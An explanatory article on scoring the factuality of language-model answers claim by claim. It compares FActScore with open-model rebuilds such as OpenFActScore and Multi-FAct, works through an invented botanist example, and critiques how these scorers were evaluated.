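# Scoring factuality claim by claim with open models: OpenFActScore, related frameworks, and how they compare with closed judges

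## What an atomic-claim factuality score measures

An atomic-claim factuality score is the share of the statements in a language model's answer that a chosen body of text supports. A program splits the answer into short statements, looks up evidence for each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. Researchers use these scores to compare how reliable models are in long answers, such as biographies. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known score of this kind.

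Scoring involves a subject model that writes the answer, an extractor that splits it into statements, and a verifier that checks whether the evidence supports each statement. In the default version of FActScore, the extractor and the verifier were both commercial OpenAI models, so anyone who wanted a score had to pay OpenAI and rely on the company to keep those models running. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced both with models that anyone can download.

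### Why one verdict fails on a long answer

A 150-word biography is usually partly right and partly wrong, unlike a reply that names the capital of Australia, which is one or the other. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT made about 35 separate statements per biography, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

A whole-answer judge gives one verdict on an entire text, so it has to label almost every such biography false. A biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one the model made up entirely. Some earlier researchers added a third label for partial support, but people can easily disagree about what counts as partial.

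Min and colleagues therefore score units smaller than a sentence. Each unit is an atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information. They call it an "atomic fact", though it may be false. A verifier checks each claim against a knowledge source, a body of text that the user of the score considers reliable, such as Wikipedia. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims the extractor took from the answer.

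A claim can be true but count as unsupported because Wikipedia omits it. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the rest of the web for evidence. They found support for three.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a subject model generates this text about an invented botanist: "Ingrid Solvang was a Norwegian botanist born in 1931. She taught at the University of Bergen and wrote a field guide to mosses, which appeared in 1968 and won a national book prize." The knowledge source has one article about her, which gives her birth year as 1934. The article confirms her nationality, her profession, the post in Bergen and the 1968 field guide, but does not mention a prize.

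| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ingrid Solvang was Norwegian. | Supported |
| Ingrid Solvang was a botanist. | Supported |
| Ingrid Solvang was born in 1931. | Not supported (the article has 1934) |
| Ingrid Solvang taught at the University of Bergen. | Supported |
| Ingrid Solvang wrote a field guide to mosses. | Supported |
| The field guide appeared in 1968. | Supported |
| The field guide won a national book prize. | Not supported (the article has no prize) |

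The source supports five of the seven claims, so the factual precision is 5/7, or 71.4 percent. A judge scoring the whole answer would have called the biography false, and one scoring each sentence would have marked both sentences false, since each contains an unsupported claim. The score also treats the birth year, which the source contradicts, the same as the prize, which the source doesn't mention.

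In symbols, let S(y) be the number of supported claims in an answer y, and N(y) the number of all its claims. Then:

f(y) = S(y) / N(y)

FActScore of a model = the average of f(y) over all prompts that the model answered

FActScore excludes prompts that the model declined to answer. It averages the scores of individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If 9 of 10 claims are supported in one biography and 20 of 40 in another, the model's FActScore is 70 percent, although only 29 of the 50 claims (58 percent) are supported.

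The Python package that Min and colleagues released departs from this formula by penalizing short answers by default. If an answer has N claims and N is less than ten, the package multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/N) (source code, Min 2023). For the seven claims about Solvang, the factor is 0.65, which cuts the score from 71.4 to 46.5 percent. Setting the parameter "gamma" to 0 switches the penalty off. The scores in the 2023 paper do not include the penalty, so comparing new results with them requires either switching it off or using the unpenalized score that the package also reports.

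### Precision, recall and F1@K

Precision doesn't measure how much a model leaves out, so a model that gives three safe facts and stops can score 100 percent. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and advised people to report, with every score, how often the model declined to answer and how many claims it made per answer. In their comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

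Later scorers put the amount of information into the score itself. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use a measure called F1@K, which they took from an earlier scorer named SAFE. For an answer with S supported claims out of N:

Precision: P = S / N

Recall: R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims at which an answer gets full marks for recall. With K set to 10, the Solvang biography has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1@K of 0.59. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of task, as the median number of claims in all the models' answers. (Their printed formula for S contains an extra division by the number of claims. Their own description of S as a number of claims is the one to implement.)

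*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses these formulas, with GPT-5 as the judge, but sets K to the median number of supported claims. Other researchers doubt that any fixed K can represent what a complete answer would contain, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) simply reports the number of supported claims alongside precision.

### Three assumptions

FActScore rests on three assumptions, which Min and colleagues set out together with the formula:

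1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the knowledge source supports a claim.
2. Every claim matters equally.
3. The pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, but there are exceptions. About 70 percent of the disagreements between two annotators were over claims that were genuinely debatable. One was the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article includes "inventor", but Alexander Graham Bell had built a metal detector, the device that made Fischer's name, some fifty years before him. Wikipedia is also occasionally inconsistent. The text of its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gives 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gives 2008.

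The second assumption is a convention, and it makes the score sensitive to how finely the extractor divides text into claims. FActScore's extraction prompt includes an example answer about the astronaut Michael Collins that splits one clause into five overlapping claims. The first is that he became an astronaut, and each of the next four adds a detail, ending with his selection by NASA in 1963. If the clause is true, it adds five supported claims to the score, while a simpler fact adds one.

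The problems grow outside biographies. Song and colleagues point out that answers to open questions often contain advice, opinions and figures of speech, which no source could confirm. If an extractor turns "betacyanin is like a superhero cape" into a claim, the answer's score drops even though the answer may contain no factual errors.

### The human labels behind most later tests

Human labels show how well an automatic scorer works, and many of the tests since 2023 are based on labels collected by Min and colleagues. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of prominence and four regions of the world, and asked three subject models for a biography of each person. Two were OpenAI models, InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT. The third, PerplexityAI, combines a language model with a search engine.

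InstructGPT drafted the lists of claims, and freelancers corrected them, splitting 18 percent of the claims and merging 34 percent. A second group of freelancers with fact-checking experience then searched English Wikipedia and labeled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

Two people labelled each biography in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96 percent of the labels for InstructGPT, 90 percent for ChatGPT and 88 percent for PerplexityAI. This agreement limits how closely an automatic verifier can be expected to match human labels. A verifier that differs from the human label on one PerplexityAI claim in ten does about as well as a second person would.

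Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5 percent, ChatGPT at 58.3 and PerplexityAI at 71.5. These scores depend heavily on which people the prompts ask about. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the most prominent group to 16 percent for the most obscure, so a list with more celebrities would have produced a much higher average. A FActScore describes a model on a particular set of prompts, and comparing scores from different sets makes little sense.

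### Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator

The label "Irrelevant" covers two situations. In one, a claim depends on an earlier claim that is unsupported. For example, if an actor never appeared in a certain series, it no longer matters whether that series was on television. This is common in ChatGPT-style biographies. In the other, a whole sentence has nothing to do with the person in the prompt. This affected 0.5 percent of InstructGPT's biographies and 1.3 percent of ChatGPT's, but 24.7 percent of PerplexityAI's, because PerplexityAI often copied search results about something else.

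Min and colleagues told annotators that irrelevant claims should be removed from the biography without being checked, but the published scores still count these claims in the total. For InstructGPT, 42.3 percent of all labels, including those for irrelevant claims, were Supported, and the model answered 99.5 percent of the prompts. Dividing the first number by the second gives 42.5 percent, which matches the published score. The same calculation reproduces the other two scores.

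| Subject model (all figures in percent) | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Published human score | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

All three scores rise when the irrelevant claims are excluded. PerplexityAI gains the most, almost 14 points, and its lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to 21. The ranking of the models stays the same.

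The verifiers in FActScore can only label a claim "true" or "false", while the human annotators can also mark it irrelevant. One biography in the data credits the singer Ylona Garcia with a role in a series called *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*. The annotators found no support for the role, so they marked the claim that the series is a TV show as irrelevant, and it counted against the model. A verifier may well label that claim true, which would push the automatic score above the human one. Some of the gap between human and automatic scores may therefore come from the difference in labels, even if the verifier assesses the evidence correctly.

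### The two automatic estimators of 2023

Human labelling costs $4 per biography, which is too expensive for routine use, so Min and colleagues built automatic versions. In all of them, InstructGPT extracts the claims. For each claim, a search model finds the five most relevant passages on the person's page in an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The verifier receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?"

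FActScore recommended two verifiers. One is ChatGPT, and the program searches its reply for the words "true" and "false". The other combines two open models. The first is Meta's LLaMA 7B, further trained to follow instructions, and the program compares the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". The second is a non-parametric model, which estimates how likely words are by looking them up in the retrieved text. The program hides each word of the claim in turn, uses this model to estimate how likely the hidden word is, and averages the results. The claim counts as supported only if LLaMA gives "True" the higher probability and the average is above 0.3.

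The table compares the results with the human scores. The number in brackets is the score error, the human score minus the machine score in percentage points. A negative error means the machine score was too high.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 (−5.1) | 65.1 (−6.8) | 72.3 (−0.8) |
| LLaMA alone | 56.6 (−14.1) | 75.4 (−17.1) | 71.6 (−0.1) |
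| LLaMA with the non-parametric model | 41.1 (+1.4) | 58.7 (−0.4) | 61.6 (+9.9) |

Min and colleagues summarize these results as an error rate of less than 2 percent, which is correct only if one picks the best verifier for each subject model after seeing the human scores. That isn't possible for a new model without human labels. With the same verifier for all three models, the error reaches 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for the LLaMA combination, though both verifiers ranked the models correctly.

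The term "error rate" is also misleading, because the score error can be small even when many verdicts are wrong. A verifier that guessed at random would give every model 50 percent, which is only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 points from the one for ChatGPT. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Min and colleagues found this effect when they measured how well each verifier picked out unsupported claims. As a verifier, ChatGPT did better for all three subject models, with F1 scores of 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8 out of 100, compared with 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3 for the LLaMA combination. Most of its mistakes, however, were accepting unsupported claims, so they added up. The LLaMA combination made more mistakes, but they roughly balanced when the subject model was InstructGPT or ChatGPT.

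ChatGPT was the better verifier for finding the false statements in a particular answer, but the open combination more accurately estimated the average score of a model similar to InstructGPT or ChatGPT.

The two verifiers also rank models very similarly by factuality, with a correlation of 0.99 across the twelve language models that Min and colleagues scored with both. But the scores themselves differ considerably. GPT-4 gets 73.1 percent from ChatGPT and 59.9 percent from the LLaMA combination. ChatGPT's own output gets 71.6 and 60.4 percent, so the verifiers rank these two models in opposite order.

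### Open code, open weights and fully open models

An open verifier has existed since 2023, and on some tests it matched the human scores more closely than the closed verifier did. The full scorer was still not open, because both versions needed InstructGPT to extract the claims. People use "open" to mean several things here, and these offer different kinds of protection.

FActScore's code has been open from the beginning under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can read and change it, including its prompts and counting rules. But the code that Min published extracts claims by sending every sentence to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down on January 4, 2024, according to the company's *Deprecations*. The program can no longer extract claims from a new answer unless someone changes the extractor. OpenAI also plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the ChatGPT verifier, on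 October 23, 2026, and GPT-5, the judge in *Only Say What You Know*, on December 11, 2026, about seven months after that paper appeared.

Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own machines. The owner cannot withdraw copies already saved, so a laboratory can keep using the same verifier for years. The weights can still be hard to get, however. Min and colleagues released their LLaMA verifier as a set of changes to Meta's original LLaMA 7B, which users had to obtain separately. Lage and Ostermann note that by 2025 the original weights were no longer easy to get.

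A fully open model is released with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Researchers can therefore check whether the model saw the test biographies or their labels during training, which they can't do with the weights alone. Of the four models that Lage and Ostermann tried as replacements, Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 have open weights, and only Olmo is fully open.

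## OpenFActScore and other scorers rebuilt on open models

OpenFActScore runs FActScore's steps on any chat model that a user can download from Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Lage and Ostermann released the paper on July 8, 2025. They started from Min's FActScore code and rewrote the part that loads and prompts the models. They tested four models on both extracting and checking claims, then chose Olmo for extraction and Gemma for checking.

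The switch removes the OpenAI bill, which Min put at about $1 per 100 sentences. Lage and Ostermann give no hardware or running times, so the cost of a local run is unclear.

### How the pipeline works

The program splits the answer into sentences and sends them to the extractor one at a time. A separate check is meant to detect answers in which the subject model declined to reply. In Min's code this check is off by default, and its general version recognizes only replies that start with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more". If the check misses a refusal, the extractor may turn it into claims.

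The program gives the extractor each sentence along with an example of a sentence that people have already split into claims. It picks the most similar example from a list published by Min and colleagues, using BM25, a standard search formula that scores sentences by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. For the sentence about Ingrid Solvang's post in Bergen, BM25 would rank an example about another university teacher highly.

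The original FActScore prompt put the instruction, the examples and the sentence in one block of text. Newer chat models accept a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a separate user message. Lage and Ostermann moved the example into the system prompt and told the extractor not to introduce new entities or stray from the subject of the sentence, and to list its claims with hyphens. The user message contains only the request and the sentence.

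It isn't clear how many examples OpenFActScore's extraction prompt contains. Min's code puts eight in every biography prompt, seven fixed and one chosen by BM25. Lage and Ostermann describe a single example, but they also write that they built the prompt the same way as the original.

Retrieval works as before, and the verifier still receives five Wikipedia passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" A new system prompt tells it to answer with one of those two words and nothing else. (The template in the paper's appendix has a slot for the passages but none for the claim. Anyone who rebuilds the prompt from the paper has to add it.)

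Finally, the program searches the reply for a verdict. If a reply contains both of the two words, Min's code counts the one that appears later, although Lage and Ostermann say it takes the first. If the reply contains neither, the claim counts as supported unless the reply includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information". These rules don't matter for a verifier that replies with one word, but they can decide many verdicts for one that writes longer replies. It is therefore worth reading some of a new verifier's raw replies before trusting the score.

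| Step | FActScore | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | InstructGPT | Any chat model on Hugging Face (Olmo in the final version) |
| Example for the extractor | In the same text as the request | In the system prompt |
| Evidence | Five Wikipedia passages | Five Wikipedia passages |
| Verifier | ChatGPT, or LLaMA with the non-parametric model | Any chat model on Hugging Face (Gemma in the final version) |
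| Reading the verdict | Reply text for ChatGPT, word probabilities for LLaMA | Reply text in all published tests |

The software can also compare the probabilities of "True" and "False", as the LLaMA verifier did, but Lage and Ostermann reported no results for this option.

Lage and Ostermann also don't fully identify the models they used. They cite the technical reports for Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 without giving sizes, although each family includes small and large models. Their reference for Qwen is to a paper about a software library, so even the model's generation is uncertain. Anyone trying to replicate their work exactly would need to get the model names from the code or from them.

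### Testing the extractors

Lage and Ostermann tested the extractors by comparing the extracted claims with the human-corrected claims from 2023. They used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then matches each word with the closest word in the other text and combines the similarities into an F1 score, which is 1 for identical texts.

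For each machine-made claim, they computed the BERTScore against every human claim from the same sentence and kept the highest score. The results are averages of these highest scores.

| Extractor | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.867 |
| Olmo | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.682 | 0.888 | 0.867 | 0.813 |
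| Qwen | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.617 | 0.619 |

Gemma and Olmo perform almost equally well. Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo for the final version because its training data and code are public. Only the weights of the verifier, Gemma, are public, so the pipeline is not fully open.

Llama 3.1 had the best score on two of the three sets and a very poor one on the third. Lage and Ostermann do not explain the drop. All three sets contain biographies of the same people, so a formatting problem seems more likely to me than difficulty splitting the sentences.

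A larger weakness is that the method doesn't penalize missing claims. The second sentence of the Solvang biography contains four claims, about her post, her book, its date and its prize. An extractor that returned only the first, in the same words as the human annotator, would get a perfect 1.0, because the average includes only the claims the extractor produced. Missing claims can still change the factuality score. If the extractor leaves out the unsupported claim about the prize, the biography's score rises from 5/7 (71 percent) to 5/6 (83 percent).

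Best-match scoring also doesn't penalize an extractor for repeating a claim, and it penalizes small errors too lightly when they change a fact. For example, "Solvang taught at the University of Oslo" differs from the correct claim by one word, so its BERTScore would probably be high even though the source doesn't support it.

The test also includes no closed model for comparison. Lage and Ostermann conclude that open models can approximate closed systems, but they did not compute a BERTScore for InstructGPT, the extractor they replaced. InstructGPT would have had an advantage in that comparison because it wrote the first drafts of the human-corrected claims.

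Qwen's low score is weak evidence that it splits sentences badly. Lage and Ostermann noticed that it wrote out its reasoning before answering, which made its output longer and less like the human claims. Min's code takes everything after the first hyphen and splits it at each further hyphen, so it would include a list inside the reasoning among the claims. Lage and Ostermann also describe a limit of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) on the extractor's output, which a model that reasons at length could reach before listing any claims. They left a better prompt for Qwen to future work. A fairer test would turn the reasoning off or delete it before the program looks for claims.

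### Testing the verifiers

In the second test, the four models checked claims from the human data against the retrieved passages. Lage and Ostermann then compared the models' scores with the human ones. The numbers in brackets are score errors, and a negative error again means the machine score was too high. The last column adds up the three errors, ignoring their signs.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of errors |
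|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 (−6.3) | 60.0 (−1.7) | 67.3 (+4.2) | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 (−2.8) | 56.7 (+1.6) | 62.5 (+9.0) | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 (−0.3) | 49.7 (+8.6) | 52.6 (+18.9) | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 (−24.6) | 78.4 (−20.1) | 82.4 (−10.9) | 55.6 |

This is the paper's best evidence that an open verifier can replace a closed one. The same sum for the 2023 verifiers is 12.7 for ChatGPT and 11.7 for LLaMA with the non-parametric model, so Gemma, an easily available model used with a simple prompt, falls between them. All four open verifiers rank the three subject models correctly.

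However, the open verifiers understate the differences between the subject models. Human annotators scored PerplexityAI 29 points above InstructGPT. The gap was 24.7 points with ChatGPT as the verifier, 18.5 with Gemma, 17.2 with Llama 3.1 and 9.8 with Qwen. Gemma ranks these two models correctly but underestimates PerplexityAI's lead by about a third.

The test covers only average scores, in which wrong verdicts can cancel out. Lage and Ostermann do not report how often each model judged individual claims correctly, so the table doesn't show whether Gemma is good at finding the false statements in an answer.

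OpenFActScore also gets several signs wrong in discussing its results. It says a negative error means the verifier's score is too low, but the errors in its table are human scores minus machine scores, so a negative error means the score is too high. The text gives Olmo's errors as +24.6, +20.1 and −10.9 and calls the model inconsistent. In the table all three are negative, so Olmo's scores are too high every time. The text also says Llama 3.1 slightly overestimates PerplexityAI, but Llama 3.1 gives it 62.5 percent, below the human score of 71.5. A reader who used the text to correct for these errors would move the scores further from the human ones.

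Olmo therefore accepts far too many claims, at least with this prompt and this way of reading replies. It was nearly the best extractor but by far the worst verifier, so doing well in one role doesn't mean a model will do well in the other.

### Which claims the scores count

The human scores in the table include irrelevant claims in the total, as Min and colleagues did. Lage and Ostermann note that human annotators skipped irrelevant sentences without checking them, but do not say whether the machine scores include irrelevant claims. If their program also skipped these sentences, the human and machine scores measure different quantities.

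Min's code has an option for reusing the claims in the human data, which takes InstructGPT's original claims from every annotated sentence without checking whether an annotator marked the sentence as irrelevant. The two totals are similar if Lage and Ostermann used this option unchanged, but they may not be if Lage and Ostermann used the human-corrected claims with labels.

The answer matters because the human scores are 6 to 14 points higher when irrelevant claims are excluded. The next table compares the sum of errors under both assumptions.

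| Verifier | Sum of errors if machine scores include irrelevant claims | Sum of errors if they exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen | 27.8 | 54.3 |
| Olmo | 55.6 | 34.5 |

Gemma ranks first in both columns, so choosing it as the verifier is still justified. But its total error nearly doubles in the second column, mostly because its score for PerplexityAI would be 18 points too low. Olmo would move from a distant last place to about the same level as Llama 3.1. Until someone checks which claims the program counted, the finding that Gemma is as accurate as the 2023 verifiers remains provisional.

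### What the correlation of 0.99 shows

In the last experiment, Lage and Ostermann ran the complete pipeline, with Olmo as the extractor and Gemma as the verifier. They scored biographies written by ten subject models and released by Min and colleagues in 2023, then compared the results with those from the two original versions of FActScore.

| Subject model | FActScore with ChatGPT | FActScore with LLaMA and the non-parametric model | OpenFActScore |
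|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| MPT Chat 7B | 30.1 | 27.9 | 20.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 25.1 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

OpenFActScore's scores correlate with those of both original versions at above 0.99, where 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a straight line. But correlation ignores differences in level and scale. OpenFActScore's scores are on average 14.6 points lower than those with ChatGPT as the verifier, and 7.9 points lower than those with the LLaMA combination. GPT-4's score drops from 73.1 percent to 50.1 percent. A score from OpenFActScore therefore isn't directly comparable with a published FActScore.

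OpenFActScore also tends to show smaller differences between models. A straight line through the ten results gives an OpenFActScore of roughly 0.69 times the ChatGPT-based score, minus 1 point, so a ten-point difference between two models typically shrinks to about seven. Some differences shrink much more. For example, Alpaca 13B is 8.8 points ahead of Vicuna 7B with ChatGPT as the verifier but only one point ahead in OpenFActScore.

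A high correlation is also easy to reach when the subject models differ this much. With the ChatGPT version, the best model scores over 70 percent and the worst scores 17, so almost any reasonable scorer would rank the best above the worst. The two versions from 2023 correlated just as closely with each other, even though their scores for GPT-4 were very different.

Lage and Ostermann write that the ranking of the models stays the same. That is true of the ChatGPT version but not of the LLaMA version, which puts ChatGPT half a point above GPT-4. The two models missing from their table would have made a harder test. Min and colleagues scored twelve models, and their two versions disagree on the order of three pairs:

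- GPT-4 and ChatGPT
- Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B
- Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B

Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 7B do not appear in the new comparison, so only the first pair remains. People often use a factuality score to choose between models of similar quality, but the experiment provides very little evidence about such cases.

### Are the lower scores more accurate?

Lower scores could be more accurate, since the ChatGPT verifier gave scores that were too high in 2023. Lage and Ostermann can't settle this, because they compared the full pipeline only with other automatic scores. They used human labels for 183 people to test the extractor and the verifier separately, but did not report a result for the two together.

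OpenFActScore's results are probably too low, judging by a rough check on two of the models. Min and colleagues chose the 500 people in the larger set in the same way as the 183 in the labelled set, so human scores should be similar on both. On the larger set, OpenFActScore gives InstructGPT 35.9 percent and ChatGPT 46.5, about 7 and 12 points below the human scores on the labelled set. The LLaMA version gives 41.7 and 60.4, which are much closer. The larger set doesn't seem to be harder, because both 2023 versions gave the two models slightly higher scores on it than on the labelled set.

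Gemma alone doesn't explain this. When it checked claims from the human data, InstructGPT scored 48.8 percent and ChatGPT 60.0, both about 13 points higher than in the full pipeline. The package's penalty for short answers can't be the main reason either, since GPT-4 averages 61 claims per biography and still lost 23 points. Undetected refusals would lower the scores of some models, but InstructGPT answered 99.8 percent of the prompts.

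Counting irrelevant claims might account for up to half of the 13 points, if the verifier test excluded them and the full pipeline did not. Olmo's claims are the most likely source of the rest. The system prompt includes the instruction "do not repeat facts in the system prompt", possibly because models copied claims from the example during development. If Olmo still did so, a claim about someone else would end up in Solvang's biography, and her Wikipedia page would not support it. The average best-match score could stay fairly high if this happened only occasionally.

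Lage and Ostermann do not report the number of claims per answer, which would help test this explanation. A user can count the claims each extractor produces from the same answers and read the ones that only Olmo produced.

### Multi-FAct

*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ran both steps on an open model before OpenFActScore did. It replaced InstructGPT and ChatGPT with Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and kept the non-parametric model as a second check, with the same threshold of 0.3. It was designed to compare how factual language models are in nine languages.

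They also compared the full pipeline with human scores, a test missing from OpenFActScore. On 44 of ChatGPT's English biographies, the human average was 62.6 percent and the machine average was 64.0 percent, a score error of −1.4 points. With so few biographies, an error of this size could easily be due to chance.

Scores for individual biographies were much less reliable. Their correlation with the human scores was 0.84, and the errors had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so errors of ten points or more were common. The machine scores also varied about half as much as the human ones, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points against 23.8. The pipeline seems to have scored very good biographies too low and very bad ones too high. This makes it more useful for estimating a model's average score than for deciding which answers to trust.

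Mistral-7B needed the second check. Shafayat and colleagues translated the human-labelled biographies into eight other languages and scored them with different verifiers. The table gives the average error over these languages.

| Verifier | Average score error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without retrieved passages | −27.6 |
| GPT-3.5 with passages | −17.5 |
| Mistral-7B with passages | −16.9 |
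| Non-parametric model alone | −12.1 |
| Mistral-7B with passages and the non-parametric model | +0.4 |

Without the second check, the open and closed verifiers overestimated factuality by about the same amount. The non-parametric model brought the average error close to zero by rejecting many of the claims that Mistral-7B had accepted. Errors for individual languages ranged from −1.6 to +2.9 points, so the final average of 0.4 is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Random guessing would again have looked deceptively good, because its error of 8.9 points was smaller than that of any of the first four methods.

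Multi-FAct runs entirely on open models only when the text is in English. For other languages, GPT-3.5 first translates the answer into English, because the non-parametric model works only in English and Wikipedia's coverage varies greatly between languages. Shafayat and colleagues also tried Google Translate, but it did not keep the person's gender consistent, and the average error rose from 0.4 to 3.8 points. At the time, they found no small open model that could extract claims in all the languages they needed.

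Translation itself had little effect on the correlation with human scores, which stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for the eight translated versions. The choice of Wikipedia edition mattered more. When translated articles from another language's edition replaced English Wikipedia, errors grew as the articles got shorter, and they were largest for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. Combining several European editions reduced the error to almost zero.

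Their application also shows why precision should be reported with the number of claims. In biographies of national leaders, GPT-4 scored only slightly lower in Bengali (58.2 percent) than in English (61.5 percent), but the English biographies were longer and contained many more correct claims.

### OpenFactCheck

*OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for building fact-checkers from interchangeable parts. One module checks the claims in a text, a second measures the factuality of a language model, and a third tests fact-checkers on human-labeled data. The framework is meant to make results comparable, since researchers had been using different benchmarks and measures.

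The published tests used commercial models, so they don't show how accurate the framework would be with an open extractor and verifier. However, users can add their own components, and the third module provides a common way to compare open and closed checkers.

The code appears to be in active use. OpenTrain's *OpenFactCheck*, a catalog page about the software, records a change on June 17, 2026 and lists an older copy of the repository as archived. The current version has an AGPL-3.0 licence, which is stricter than FActScore's MIT licence. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to make the modified source code available to its users.

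## Extracting the claims

The extractor determines which statements a scorer counts, so it can change a score even if the verifier labels every claim correctly. Anyone building an extractor has to choose whether to extract every statement or only those a source could confirm, and how much surrounding text to give it. They also need a way to fix claims that make no sense on their own.

FActScore extracts every claim, one sentence at a time, without rewriting the claims to make sense on their own. Song and colleagues found that it turned part of an actor's biography into the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." The missing name matters little in FActScore, because the program is already told whose Wikipedia page to search. A scorer that sends each claim to a web search engine needs the actor's name in the claim.

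### One sentence, three splits

Suppose the biography of Ingrid Solvang, the invented botanist, continues: "She left the university in 1972 because it had closed its herbarium." According to the knowledge source, she did leave the University of Bergen, and the university did close its herbarium, a collection of dried plants. But the herbarium closed in 1971, and she left in 1974 to write a book.

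| Split | Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Ingrid Solvang left the University of Bergen in 1972. | Not supported |
| Good | The University of Bergen closed its herbarium before Ingrid Solvang left. | Supported |
| Good | Ingrid Solvang left the University of Bergen because it had closed its herbarium. | Not supported |
| Too fine | She worked at a university. | Supported |
| Too fine | The university had a herbarium. | Supported |
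| Too fine | The herbarium closed. | Supported |
| Too fine | The university closed the herbarium. | Supported |
| Too fine | She left the university. | Supported |
| Too fine | She left the university in 1972. | Not supported |
| Too fine | She left the university because of the herbarium. | Not supported |
| Changed meaning | Ingrid Solvang left the University of Bergen. | Supported |
| Changed meaning | The University of Bergen closed its herbarium in 1972. | Not supported |

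The good split gives the sentence a score of 1/3, or 33 percent. Each claim names the person and the university, and two claims are false, one because of the wrong date and the other because of the wrong cause. The over-fine split contains the same two errors, but five easy and partly repetitive claims raise the score to 71 percent. Its claims would also be useless for a web search because they contain pronouns.

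The last split scores 50 percent. It attaches the date to the wrong event and drops the cause. The subject model never gave a date for the closure, so the extractor introduced the date error, but that error still lowers the subject model's score.

### Extracting only what a source could confirm

VeriScore's extractor takes only verifiable claims, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. Song and colleagues define these claims as describing a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", meaning the details of time, place or identity that show which one is meant. Under this rule, Solvang's departure and its date belong in one claim.

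The extractor receives the sentence it has to split, set off by markers, with up to three sentences before it and up to one after it. If the text answers a question, the prompt includes the question too. This context lets the extractor replace pronouns with names as it writes the claims. SAFE replaces them in a separate step, with one model call per claim, and then uses another call to check each claim's relevance. Song and colleagues put the cost of those two prompts at about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4, not counting the text inserted into them.

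Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and chose the list that better covered the verifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. This is strong evidence that VeriScore's extractor does what its designers intended, but it's less informative about SAFE as a whole, because Song and colleagues saved time and money by running SAFE without its relevance check, the step meant to remove unsuitable claims.

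Splitting some statements into smaller claims always loses part of their meaning. In one sentence from the VeriScore data, a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A source can confirm both the title and the reputation without confirming that the title strengthened the reputation. Keeping the sentence whole preserves this link, but a search result is less likely to confirm all of a long claim. In samples of 200, VeriScore's claims from answers to everyday questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies.

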